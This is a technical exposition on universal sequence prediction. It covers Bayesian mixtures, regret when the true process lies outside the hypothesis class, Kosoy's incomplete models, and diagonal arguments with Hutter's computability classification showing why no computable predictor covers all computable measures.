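One half of the proof starts with a predictor that works and groups histories by its forecasts, rounded more and more finely. This produces a countable list of grouping rules. Since the forecasts approach the true probabilities, histories in the same group must eventually have nearly equal true probabilities too.

For the other half, Noguchi constructs a predictor from the list. It starts with a coarse rule and forecasts with the frequencies observed so far in the current group. Once a group has enough data, the predictor splits it into finer groups and uses the old data as their starting sample. Unlike Ryabko's proof, this construction is explicit, but it requires the list to be given. Noguchi's most general example, for strategies in repeated games, is the list of all rules that a program can compute. That list covers every strategy with a finite memory,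 even if the strategy's probabilities are uncomputable.

The condition for the looser standard is also sufficient for vanishing average log loss. A predictor whose forecasts are accurate at almost all times can still incur infinite log loss at one of the remaining steps, by giving probability zero to something that happens. Mixing each forecast with a small fixed share of a fair coin limits the loss at any one step, so the rare bad steps add nothing to the average in the limit. The fair coin adds a small average loss, but a mixture of such predictors with smaller and smaller shares removes it. This argument does not work in reverse. Average log loss is an expectation over all the data a process might produce, and it can tend to zero even if long runs of bad forecasts keep recurring on almost every sequence. Noguchi's theorem therefore leaves open whether the condition is necessary for log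 loss.

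## What a mixture does when the true process is outside its class

The earlier mixture of three coins, with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, doesn't include a coin that lands 1 with probability 9/10, so its total loss on such a coin is unbounded. But as we saw with the irrational coins, a mixture loses at most $\log(1/w)$ bits more than any component with weight $w$, whatever generates the data. For this mixture, that is at most 1.6 bits more than the best component. The 3/4 coin loses an average of about 0.105 bits per toss on data from the 9/10 coin, so the mixture's expected loss over 1,000 tosses is at most about 106 bits.

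This guarantee is only as good as the best component. On the sequence 010101…, the best of the three coins is the fair one, which has a loss of one bit per symbol, and the mixture does no better.

The weights also can't be read as probabilities that the hypotheses are true. Suppose the class contains only the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin, with equal starting weights, and the real coin is fair. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the 3/4 coin by three, and each 0 divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, one symbol typically leads the other by about 80, which puts the odds at about $3^{80}$ to 1 in favor of one of the coins. The leading symbol changes infinitely often, so almost all the weight keeps moving from one false hypothesis to the other, and the forecast keeps swinging between nearly 1/4 and nearly 3/4.

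When the true process may lie outside the class, a natural measure of success is *regret*, a predictor's loss minus that of a class member on the same data. If a mixture gives every member of a countable class positive weight, then by the bound above its average regret per symbol against each member vanishes, whatever generates the data.

### A class that defeats every mixture over it

*Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs an uncountable class for which some predictor has vanishing average regret on all data, yet every Bayesian mixture over the class has regret that grows in proportion to $n$ on some data. The theorem covers continuous priors like Laplace's as well as countable sums.

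The construction uses a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3. Let $S$ be the set of sequences of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones approaches 1/3 at a certain rate, slow enough that the coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. The class consists of one measure $\mu_x$ for each sequence $x$ in $S$, defined on the alphabet $\{0,1,2\}$. As long as the data agree with $x$, $\mu_x$ gives the next symbol the same probabilities as the coin does. After the first disagreement, it gives the symbol 2 probability 1 at every step.

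Let the data be one of the sequences $x$ in $S$. The member $\mu_x$ and the coin both lose about 0.918 bits per symbol. The coin is not in the class, but a predictor that gives it weight 1/3 loses at most 1.6 bits more than $\mu_x$ in total. Ryabko splits the remaining weight between a uniform guess over the three symbols and a mixture of all sequences that end in an endless run of 2s, so that the predictor also works on data containing 2s.

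A mixture over the class does much worse. Suppose its prior picks $x$ by tossing the 1/3 coin. After any history of zeros and ones, the only members that still have weight are those whose sequence matches the whole history, which forecast like the coin, and those whose sequence differs only at the last symbol, which forecast a 2 with certainty. If the last symbol was a 1, the matching members hold a third of the weight, so the mixture gives a 2 probability 2/3. After a 0, it gives a 2 probability 1/3. No 2 ever comes, but the mixture keeps giving it these probabilities at every step. This loses 0.918 bits per symbol, and the mixture loses another 0.918 predicting whether each symbol is a 0 or a 1.

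No other prior does better on average. About $2^{0.918n}$ strings of length $n$ are typical beginnings of sequences in $S$, and a total weight of one is divided among them. The members that match a typical beginning therefore have a joint weight of about $2^{-0.918n}$, so the mixture loses $0.918n$ bits more than each member does by itself.

| Predictor | Average loss over 1,000 symbols, in bits |
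|---|---|
| The member $\mu_x$ that matches the data | 918 |
| Ryabko's predictor | at most 920 |
| Equal probabilities for all three symbols | 1,585 |
| Any mixture over the class | about 1,836 or more |

The bound on regret still holds for any member with positive weight. But a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of the measures $\mu_x$, so the bound does not apply to the others. Laplace's rule also gives no single coin positive weight, but its regret grows only like half the logarithm of $n$ because coins with similar biases forecast almost equally well and can substitute for each other. In Ryabko's class, $\mu_y$ cannot substitute for $\mu_x$ once $y$ departs from $x$, however long the two sequences agreed before.

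The result is also compatible with the theorem that, for any predictor, some mixture over a class matches it to within about $8\log n$ bits, because the theorem concerns data generated by members of the class. Data from $\mu_x$ soon depart from $x$ and turn into 2s, which are easy to predict. Every member gives the whole set $S$ probability zero.

Ryabko argues informally that the failure extends to other ways of combining the members, such as weighting experts by their past performance, or the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) repeats the claim for "all meaningful combinations" of members. The claim is true of methods that penalize singling out a member, since these members don't give the data enough probability to offset the penalty. A rule without such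 a penalty can succeed here. If at each step we use the forecast of any member whose sequence matches the data so far, we get the coin's forecasts. But the same rule is useless for the class of all deterministic sequences, because at every step some matching members forecast a 0 and others a 1.

### Finite memory, stationarity and an intermediate problem

Many useful uncountable classes do not have this defect. Ryabko shows that a mixture over the finite-memory processes with rational probabilities has vanishing average regret against all finite-memory processes, whatever generates the data. For each finite-memory process and each $\varepsilon>0$, some component of the mixture gives every long string of length $n$ a probability within a factor of $2^{\varepsilon n}$ of the one the process gives it. Using that component in place of the process therefore adds at most about $\varepsilon$ bits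 per symbol to the log loss on any data.

Finite-memory processes approximate every stationary process, but only on data that the stationary process itself generates. This is enough to predict stationary data with vanishing average loss, but Ryabko proves that no predictor can compete with stationary processes on arbitrary data.

The proof constructs a stationary process for each binary sequence $t$. A hidden counter increases by one with probability 2/3 and otherwise returns to zero. The process prints a special marker when the counter is at zero, and the $k$-th symbol of $t$ when it is at $k$. If the data are $t$ itself, the process assigns them the probability that the counter never resets, so its loss is $\log(3/2)$, or 0.585 bits per symbol. A predictor with vanishing average regret would have to do about as well on every binary sequence. But every predictor has a loss of at least one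 bit per symbol on some binary sequence.

A competitor that loses 0.585 bits per symbol may not be worth competing with. In Ryabko's intermediate problem, which excludes such competitors, the predictor's average loss must vanish on all data on which some member's average loss vanishes. This assumes that some member of the class predicts well enough, which is weaker than assuming that some member is the true process. If any predictor solves this problem for a class, so does some countable mixture over the class, although the theorem gives no rate.

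Even the intermediate problem has no solution for stationary processes. Suppose the counter now moves from $j$ to $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$, and otherwise returns to 1. The longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to continue, and the probability of climbing from 1 to $n$ without a reset is $1/n^2$. The new process loses about $2\log n$ bits on $t$, or 21 bits over the first 1,000 symbols. Every binary sequence has some stationary process whose average loss on it vanishes, so a solution to the intermediate problem would have to predict every sequence.

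The intermediate problem can also be solvable when it is impossible to compete with the class on all data. An example is the class with one member for each binary sequence $t$. That member gives the next symbol of $t$ probability 2/3 while the data agree with $t$, and gives both symbols probability 1/2 afterwards. Always predicting with probability 1/2 solves the intermediate problem, because the only data that a member predicts with vanishing average loss are essentially fair coin tosses. But each member loses only 0.585 bits per symbol on its own $t$, and no predictor does that well on every sequence.

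The table shows whether any predictor can make its average loss vanish (first two columns) or its average regret vanish (last column).

| Class | Data from a member | Data that some member predicts well | Any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-memory processes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stationary processes | yes | no | no |
| Members that favor one sequence by 2 to 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Ryabko's measures $\mu_x$ | yes | yes | yes, but no mixture does |

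All these differences concern average log loss. For prediction in total variation, Ryabko shows that the three problems are equivalent.

### Is a larger class the answer?

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true process, even if no predictor's average loss vanishes on all of it. Some mixture over the class is about as good as any other predictor for processes in the class, but every such mixture may be useless if the true process is outside it. The class can include anything unknown about the process as an arbitrary sequence, with a fair coin as its prior.

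This advice works well if we know which part of the process we don't understand. Suppose every second bit copies the one before it, and we know nothing about the other bits, which we call free. The class of all such sequences contains the truth by assumption. A mixture over this class that assigns probability 1/2 to each value of a free bit loses one bit per pair, all on the free bit, and no predictor has a smaller worst-case loss.

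The theorem about linear regret is a weaker general argument for large classes than it seems, because it requires an uncountable class. The class of all computable measures and the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures are both countable, and a mixture with positive weights over either has bounded regret against each member. The reason to enlarge a countable class is that even its best member may predict poorly.

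Membership in a very large class also guarantees little. The class of all sequences always contains the true one, but its guarantee is no better than blind guessing. Ryabko proves that if no predictor's average loss vanishes on every member of a class, then every predictor can be improved. We pick a member on which the predictor's average loss does not vanish, and average the predictor with that member. The new predictor loses at most one bit on that member, and at most one bit more than the old one on any other data. We can repeat this forever. So in such a class, the choice of weights has to determine which sequences we predict well, as the choice of class did before.

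In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter instead finds it "philosophically less compromising" to make assumptions about prediction strategies than about the environment. Ryabko's counterexample shows that this approach can fail for a badly chosen set of strategies, but not that it fails for the sets people normally use. The approach succeeds for finite-memory strategies.

### A pattern in half of the bits

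The copied bits are an older test case. In item 4.g of the same list, Hutter considers a binary sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and the remaining bits are incomputable. Any child would soon predict the copies, he writes, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would. If the remaining bits come from a fair coin, the whole sequence comes from a computable measure and the usual convergence theorem applies. The hard case is when the remaining bits follow no computable distribution.

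Image classification raises the same difficulty, since a simple rule may connect each picture to its label even if the pictures do not come from any computable distribution.

A mixture can fail to learn to predict copied bits even when one of its components predicts all of them correctly. Suppose a mixture has two components with equal weight. The first tosses a fair coin for the free bits and copies them correctly, while the second gets every free bit right but tosses a fair coin for the copies. After each free bit the second component has weight 2/3, and the mixture gives the correct copy a probability of 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3. The copied bit then makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. Over each pair of bits the mixture loses exactly one bit, as both components do, so it satisfies the regret bound even though its probability for the correct copy stays at 2/3 forever.

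Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalised Solomonoff-Levin mixture learns the copies. Their result covers any program that, after every possible history, either names the next bit or abstains. If the program names infinitely many bits of a sequence and is never wrong, then the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

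The proof compares $M(x)$ with $m(x)$, the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints exactly $x$ and then halts. Consider the programs that print the true history followed by a wrong bit at a position where the rule makes a prediction. We can turn each of them into a halting program by checking its output against the rule and stopping at the first disagreement. For such strings, then, $M$ is at most a constant times $m$. Changing the last bit of a string changes $m$ by at most a constant factor, because a short program can flip the bit. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times

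$$\frac{m(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})},$$

where $x_{1:n}$ ends with the correct bit. This ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence, roughly because a halting program also has to encode where to stop. Lattimore and colleagues took that last fact from a then unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.

Without normalisation, the forecasts can fail to converge. $M$ reserves some probability for the event that no further symbol appears, and after some histories this event gets almost all the conditional probability. One procedure for building such a history takes a number $n$ and starts with the empty string. Whenever the rising lower bound on $M$ for one of the two one-bit extensions exceeds $2^{-n}$, the procedure appends the other bit. Each step removes at least $2^{-n}$ of the available probability, so the process must stop. The two extensions of the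 final string then have total probability of at most $2\cdot2^{-n}$. But $n$ determines the final string, so the string has a short description and $M$ gives it a probability of at least a constant times $1/n^2$.

Lattimore and colleagues chain such strings together and then double every bit. On this sequence, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1, but it stays above a positive constant. The wrong bit's probability becomes negligible by comparison, so someone who guesses the more probable bit will eventually get every copy right, whether or not $M$ is normalised.

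The positive result makes it less urgent to include every true process in the class, but it gives no rate of convergence, unlike the bound on total loss for computable measures. It also requires a rule that is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open the case of copies that are correct only with some fixed probability. They also left open the case of a rule that runs forever on some histories of the actual sequence instead of explicitly abstaining, and suspected that the theorem fails for such rules.

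### Hypotheses that are sets of measures

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, notes that computing a forecast from a class takes more resources than computing any one of its members, so the class cannot be enlarged to include environments more complex than the forecaster. Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis describe only some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

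Such a hypothesis, an *incomplete model*, is a convex set of measures, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. One example is the set of all measures under which every second bit copies the one before it. Another is the set of all measures over three possible sensor readings that give each reading probability at least 0.1 at every step. This set fits any process that we observe through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. A Bayesian would need a prior over the measures in such a set, which would commit them to forecasts for the unknown part. An incomplete model makes no such forecasts, so it loses no weight when the unknown part behaves strangely.

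Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, a single forecaster learns every true model on the list. If the measure that generates the data belongs to a model, then with probability 1 the forecasts come arbitrarily close to the set of measures that the model allows after the data so far. In the copying example, the forecast probability that a later bit will copy its predecessor tends to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. The free bits may depend on the forecasts. The theorem also covers noisy rules, such as copies that are correct with probability 0.9, provided that a model on the list describes them.

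The method treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the forecaster gives the next copy probability 0.8, a gambler can pay 0.8 for a ticket that returns 1 if the copy is correct, and be sure of gaining 0.2. In general, whenever the forecast lies outside the convex set, some bet has a positive expected payoff under every measure in the set. Kosoy assigns each model gamblers who look for such bets. By a fixed-point theorem, the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no profit. No single gambler can therefore profit without limit, as a true model's gamblers would if the forecasts kept straying from it.

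"Close" here means close in Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability between sequences to turn one measure into the other. In the copying example, two sequences are closer the later they first differ, so disagreements about the distant future matter little. Closeness in this distance is a weaker requirement than closeness in total variation.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy later developed with Alexander Appel, applies the same idea to agents that act. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over the environments in a set. If a true hypothesis is learnable, the agent should eventually earn nearly as much as the best policy can guarantee across that set.

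The user still has to choose the hypotheses for Kosoy's list, which must be countable and contain a true model that is informative. The set of all measures is a true incomplete model of any process, but a forecaster gains nothing by learning it. The user must also decide how much the distance discounts the future and which measures each model allows after each history. If only finitely many observations are possible at each step, every model has a smallest suitable set of allowed measures, which settles the second choice. The theorem shows only that a forecaster exists. It gives no rate of convergence and doesn't analyze how much computation the forecasts would take.

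## Why no computable predictor covers every computable measure

The computable measures form a countable class, so some mixture dominates all of them. But no program can compute the forecasts of that mixture, or of any other predictor that does well on every computable measure. This result, the closest to a general theorem on the choice of class, applies to every class that includes all computable sequences and to every prediction method, mixture or not.

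### The diagonal argument

Every predictor has a bad sequence, in which each symbol is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. If a program computes the predictor's forecasts, a slightly longer program can print the bad sequence by repeatedly computing the forecast, printing the less probable symbol and adding that symbol to the history. So the bad sequence is computable, and so is the measure that gives it probability 1. The predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on this measure, so it doesn't cover every computable measure.

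Laplace's rule gives the first six symbols of its bad sequence, 010101…, probability

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac37=\tfrac1{140},$$

compared with 1/64 for a fair coin. After 1,000 symbols Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits and the coin exactly 1,000.

We can patch Laplace's rule by giving half the weight to it and half to the measure that always produces 010101…, which limits the total loss on that sequence to at most one bit. But the patched predictor is also computable, so it has its own bad sequence. It gives 1 a probability of only 1/4 at the first step, so its bad sequence starts with 1. This rules out the added measure, and from then on the forecasts are those of Laplace's rule. The bad sequence is therefore 10 followed by 010101…. We could add this sequence to the mixture too, and then the next one. Even if a program made all these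 patches at once, with decreasing weights, the result would still be computable and so have a bad sequence.

A program that computes forecasts only to a requested accuracy can't always determine which of two nearly equal probabilities is smaller. Hutter therefore has the program estimate both probabilities to within a small $\varepsilon$ and print the symbol with the smaller estimate. That symbol's true probability is at most $1/2+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the predictor gives the first $n$ symbols probability at most $0.6^n$, a loss of more than 0.7 bits per symbol.

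The predictor therefore fails by every standard we have considered. It doesn't dominate the measure, its forecasts don't converge to the truth, and even its average loss doesn't vanish. Its regret is also unbounded, because a program that prints the sequence can predict it perfectly.

The argument works only if the class includes the sequence the predictor fails on, so a computable predictor can still cover some smaller classes. Laplace's rule fails on 010101…, but it can still be used for coins, since every coin, whatever its bias, gives that infinite sequence probability zero.

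The theorem has a counterpart for distributions over whole numbers rather than sequences. Suppose a program computes a probability $P(x)$ for each positive whole number $x$, with a total of at most one. Divide the numbers into the blocks 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on, so that the $n$-th block has $2^{n-1}$ members. The least probable number in the $n$-th block has probability at most $1/2^{n-1}$, since the minimum can't exceed the average. Define a second distribution, also computable, that gives this number probability $1/(n(n+1))$ and the rest of the block zero. In the 20th block, $P$ gives the chosen number at most 1/524,288, while the second distribution gives it 1/420, more than 1,200 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as $n$ increases, so $P$ does not dominate the second distribution.

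### Putnam's criticism of Carnap

The diagonal argument against universal prediction goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and he studied Laplace's rule among others. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the goal to be a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that none could exist.

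Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces the criticism to two conditions. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Each condition looks reasonable, but the diagonal argument shows that no method meets both. (Putnam's own proof, which he based on Gödel's, was more involved than the version above.)

The first condition can express either universal reliability or universal optimality, with the class limited to what a program can compute. A mixture over all computable predictors achieves both, but it is not computable, so people can't use it.

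### Hutter's classification

If we keep the first condition, we have to relax the second, and the question is by how much. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, compares seven classes, four of semimeasures and three of measures, which differ in how computable their members are. For each pair of classes Hutter asks whether some member of the first dominates every member of the second. That makes 49 questions, counting those that compare a class with itself. The answer is yes for 15 of them, and all 49 answers follow from four results:

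1. The Solomonoff-Levin mixture $M$, which is lower semicomputable, dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.
2. Some limit-computable measure also dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.
3. No computable semimeasure dominates every computable measure.
4. No limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable measure.

Levin proved the first result and Solomonoff the second. Hutter presents the two negative results as new. A textbook proof of a weaker version of the third had minor errors, and another covered only infinite alphabets. The full proofs appeared in 2005.

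The 49 entries reduce to nine. Hutter distinguishes values that a program can compute exactly, as fractions, from values that it can compute to any accuracy, but the answers are the same for both. The answers are also the same for measures and semimeasures, except at the middle level, which only semimeasures can occupy.

| Can a predictor at this level dominate… | every computable measure? | every lower semicomputable semimeasure? | every limit-computable measure? |
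|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | no | no | no |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| Limit-computable | yes | yes | no |

The first two columns agree, so extending the class from computable measures to all lower semicomputable semimeasures does not make the predictor harder to compute.

The same diagonal argument proves the third result. A semimeasure's forecasts may add up to less than one, but the less probable symbol still has probability at most 1/2. A semimeasure that dominated every computable measure would give every string positive probability, because the fair-coin measure does, so its forecasts would be defined after every history.

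### Why Levin moved from measures to semimeasures

To compute a mixture, a program needs a list of the members. Suppose some program could list programs for all the computable measures and nothing else. Give the $m$-th measure on the list weight $1/(m(m+1))$. The measures after the $m$-th have total weight $1/(m+1)$, so we could compute the mixture to any accuracy by adding enough terms. This mixture would be computable and would dominate every computable measure, which the diagonal argument rules out. So no program can produce such a list.

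Sterkenburg explains Levin's way out by an analogy with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that return a value for every input. Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would be a computable function that also returns a value for every input. But $g$ differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2 and so on, so it is missing from the list. (If we write the functions as the rows of a table, $g$ changes the entries on the diagonal, which is where the argument gets its name.)

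The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that are undefined for some inputs. If $g$ is the seventh function on such a list, then $g(7)$ would have to equal $g(7)+1$, which only means that $g(7)$ is undefined. A program can list all these functions by listing all programs.

Semimeasures correspond to functions that may be undefined, because they allow for programs that stop printing.

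A program can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures by going through all programs that print claims of the form "the probability of $x$ is at least $q$". For each of these programs, it keeps a table of lower bounds that starts with zeros everywhere. When a claim would raise the bound for $x$, it enters the new bound and works backwards through the shorter beginnings of $x$, raising each entry where necessary to the sum of the entries for its two one-symbol extensions. If this would push the entry for the empty string above 1, it rejects the claim and never changes that table again.

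For example, suppose a program outputs a lower bound of 0.7 on the probability of 0, and then a lower bound of 0.5 on the probability of 1. The first bound raises the entries for 0 and for the empty string to 0.7. The second would raise the entry for the empty string to 1.2, so we reject it and freeze the table. The frozen table is a semimeasure, and it describes a device that prints a 0 with probability 0.7 and then stops, and otherwise prints nothing.

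Every table on the list therefore converges to a semimeasure. The list also includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure. If a program's outputs are lower bounds that converge to a semimeasure, then the sum of the bounds for $x0$ and $x1$ is also a valid lower bound for $x$, the entry for the empty string never exceeds 1, and the table converges to that semimeasure. Many programs describe the same semimeasure, so the list contains repetitions, but they are harmless.

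The same procedure fails for measures because a frozen table is not a measure. We also can't fill in the missing probability whenever a program fails to supply it, because we can't tell a program that will never supply the next value from one that is just slow.

The first of Hutter's four results follows easily from the list. We give the $i$-th semimeasure the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, run all the approximations side by side, and add up the weighted lower bounds. The total rises towards the mixture, so the mixture is lower semicomputable and appears on its own list. It equals $M$ up to a constant factor because each dominates the other.

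Like any other predictor, $M$ has a bad sequence, but no program can print it. To do so, a program would have to determine at each step which symbol has the lower probability under $M$. It can only compute rising lower bounds on these probabilities, and the symbol with the smaller bound now may have the larger one later.

For the second result, Hutter uses Solomonoff's normalisation of $M$. It starts with probability 1 for the empty string and defines

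$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

for each symbol $a$. This is a measure, and it is nowhere smaller than $M$. If $M_{\text{norm}}(x)\ge M(x)$, then the right-hand side is at least $M(xa)$, because $M(x)$ is at least the denominator, and the inequality passes from each string to its extensions. So $M_{\text{norm}}$ dominates everything that $M$ does. The numerator and the denominator both have rising approximations, but the approximations to their ratio can rise and fall, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ is only limit-computable.

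### From the third result to the fourth with a halting oracle

Some limit-computable predictors dominate all computable measures, but none dominates all limit-computable measures. Hutter proves this with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The proof uses the fact that a function is limit-computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any accuracy.

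To see why, suppose first that the guesses $f_1,f_2,\dots$ converge to the value we want, and that we need it to within $\varepsilon$. For each $m$ in turn, we write a program that searches for a later guess more than $\varepsilon$ away from $f_m$ and halts if it finds one. We ask the oracle whether this program halts. Since the guesses converge, the answer is no for some $m$, and then $f_m$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the limit.

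Conversely, suppose that a program computes the value with the help of the oracle. We can imitate the oracle by running each queried program for $t$ steps and assuming that it never halts if it hasn't done so by then. Some of these answers may be wrong. But the computation makes only finitely many queries, so for all large enough $t$ the answers are right and the output is correct. The outputs are therefore guesses that converge to the value.

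The diagonal argument also works with oracles. If a program with a halting oracle computes a predictor, another such program can print the predictor's bad sequence. Being computable with a halting oracle is equivalent to being limit-computable, so this proves the fourth result, that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable measure. In particular, the bad sequence of $M_{\text{norm}}$ is limit-computable, and $M_{\text{norm}}$ loses about one bit per symbol on it.

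Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a direct proof, which Hutter sent him in 2000, for distributions over whole numbers. The proof resembles the argument with blocks above, but it has to work with guesses that keep changing. If two numbers in a block are equally improbable, small fluctuations could make the choice of the least probable number alternate between them forever, and the second distribution would not converge. Hutter's construction therefore keeps its current choice until the guesses have changed by about a factor of two, which can happen only finitely often.

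### There is no largest class

Of the seven classes Hutter compares, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable predictor can dominate. He notes that no largest class exists if we consider all classes, although summaries of these results sometimes describe the lower semicomputable semimeasures as the largest overall.

To see why, suppose a limit-computable semimeasure $\rho$ dominates a class. By the fourth result, $\rho$ fails to dominate some limit-computable measure $\nu$. If we add $\nu$ to the class, the average of $\rho$ and $\nu$ is limit-computable and dominates the enlarged class. We can repeat this as often as we like. For example, we can add the measure for the bad sequence of $M_{\text{norm}}$ to Levin's class, and the average of $M_{\text{norm}}$ and that measure dominates the result.

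Extending Levin's class by one hand-picked sequence is artificial, so Hutter asks for larger natural classes. He cites one example, from Schmidhuber.

### Schmidhuber's larger class

Schmidhuber's class uses dictionary order, in which 0 comes before 1 and a string comes before its extensions. The *cumulative probability* of a string $x$ is the probability that the output, finite or infinite, is $x$ or something later in the dictionary. For a fair coin, the cumulative probability of 01 is 3/4 and that of 1 is 1/2. The difference, 1/4, is the probability that the output begins with 01. The probability that the output begins with a given string is always such a difference, unless the string has no zeros, in which case it is the string's cumulative probability.

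A semimeasure is *cumulatively enumerable* if its cumulative probabilities are lower semicomputable. Each ordinary probability is then the difference of two lower semicomputable numbers, so it is limit-computable. The class includes all of Levin's semimeasures, because a cumulative probability is a sum of ordinary ones. For example, the cumulative probability of 01 is the probability of 01 plus the probability of 1.

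Following Levin's proof, Schmidhuber proves that this class also contains a member that dominates all the others. A program goes through all candidates for the cumulative probabilities and updates each candidate's table of lower bounds only when the new bounds are consistent with the order of the strings. The mixture's cumulative probabilities are the weighted sums of those of its members, so the mixture belongs to its own class, just as $M$ does. Up to a constant factor, the mixture is also the output distribution of a universal machine that receives coin flips and may revise what it has printed, provided that each revision moves the output later in dictionary order.

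The larger class adds the measure that gives probability 1 to the halting sequence, whose $n$-th symbol is 1 if the $n$-th program in a fixed numbering halts and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that may revise its output can start with all zeros, run all the programs in parallel, and change the $n$-th symbol to 1 when program $n$ halts. Every change moves the output later in lexicographic order, so this measure is cumulatively enumerable, and Schmidhuber's mixture therefore has a bounded total loss on it.

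$M$ does not dominate this measure. If it did, a universal machine that reads coin flips and cannot revise its output would print exactly the halting sequence with positive probability. After some finite run of flips, the machine would then go on to print the halting sequence with probability above 2/3. A program could start from those flips, simulate all their continuations, and choose for each position the symbol with more than half the probability. The program would thereby compute which programs halt, which is impossible.

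The practical difference is small in this example. Given the number of the first $n$ programs that halt, one can run them all until that many have stopped, which shows which ones halt. The first $n$ symbols therefore have a short description, and $M$ loses at most $2\log n$ bits on them, plus lower-order terms. So its average loss per symbol tends to zero, even though its total loss grows without limit.

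Schmidhuber's class also depends on which symbol comes first in dictionary order. Swapping the zeros and ones of the halting sequence gives a sequence in which a 1 marks a program that never halts. Approximations to this swapped sequence move earlier in dictionary order as more programs halt. If Schmidhuber's mixture dominated the measure that produces the swapped sequence, an argument like the one for $M$ would yield a second set of approximations that move later in the order. The two sets would converge on the sequence from both sides and so compute it, which is again impossible. Levin's class doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, because swapping the symbols in a lower semicomputable semimeasure gives another lower semicomputable semimeasure.

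### How computable the forecasts of $M$ are

So far we have asked how hard it is to compute the probability of a whole string, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next symbol given the history, $M(xa)/M(x)$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, determined the levels of both probabilities in the arithmetical hierarchy for $M$ and several variants.

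| Predictor | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The levels in the first two rows are the best possible. No program can produce rising or falling approximations to a quantity that the table lists as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter prove the negative entries in the last row for a particular universal machine.

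$M$ is lower semicomputable as a semimeasure but not as a predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds on the probability that $M$ gives to the next symbol. We start with a history of ones and extend it one symbol at a time, while computing better and better bounds. The sequence 111… is computable, so $M$'s forecasts on it converge to the truth, and the program must eventually find a number of ones after which the next 1 has probability above 1/2. We then write a 0 instead and go back to writing ones. This history followed by endless ones is still a computable sequence, so the program again finds a point where a 1 has probability above 1/2, and we write another 0.

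Continuing in this way gives a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, and $M$ assigns each of them a probability below 1/2. But $M$'s forecasts converge to the truth on every computable sequence, so the lower bounds we assumed can't exist. Leike and Hutter's original proof is longer and relies on the sequence of doubled bits on which Lattimore and colleagues showed that $M$'s forecasts fail to converge.

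Sterkenburg notes that both arguments still work when the programs in them have access to an oracle for the halting problem, or for any of the harder problems above it. The diagonal argument covers predictors that a program can compute with a given oracle, and the argument with inserted zeros covers those for which the program can compute only rising lower bounds. So no predictor at any level does well on everything that the predictors at that level can predict.

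The last row of the table covers what is left of $M$ when we leave out the programs that stop printing. Those programs keep $M$ from being a measure, and without them it is one, up to a constant factor. But we can't identify them by running them, because a program that has printed nothing for a long time may still print something later. Even with a halting oracle, we can't decide whether a program will go on printing forever.

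Leike and Hutter use this difficulty in a proof. They start with a question that no limit-computable procedure can answer, such as whether program $n$ halts on every input. For each $n$, they write a new program that prints $n+1$ ones and a 0, then tries program $n$ on each input in turn, printing another 0 after each success. The new program prints forever exactly when program $n$ halts on every input. They then design a universal machine that treats zeros and ones symmetrically apart from these new programs. On this machine, the string of $n+1$ ones and a 0 is $2^{-n-2}$ more probable than the string of $n+1$ zeros and a 1 if program $n$ halts on every input, and equally probable otherwise. A program that could approximate both probabilities in the limit could therefore also answer the question in the limit, so no such program exists.

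Leike and Hutter require any ideal of prediction to be at least limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything harder. $M$ and $M_{\text{norm}}$ meet this requirement. We can run a program that approximates their forecasts, interrupt it at any time and use its latest guess. But a forecaster must decide in every round when to interrupt it. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the resulting forecasts are computable. They therefore fail on some computable sequence, by the diagonal argument.

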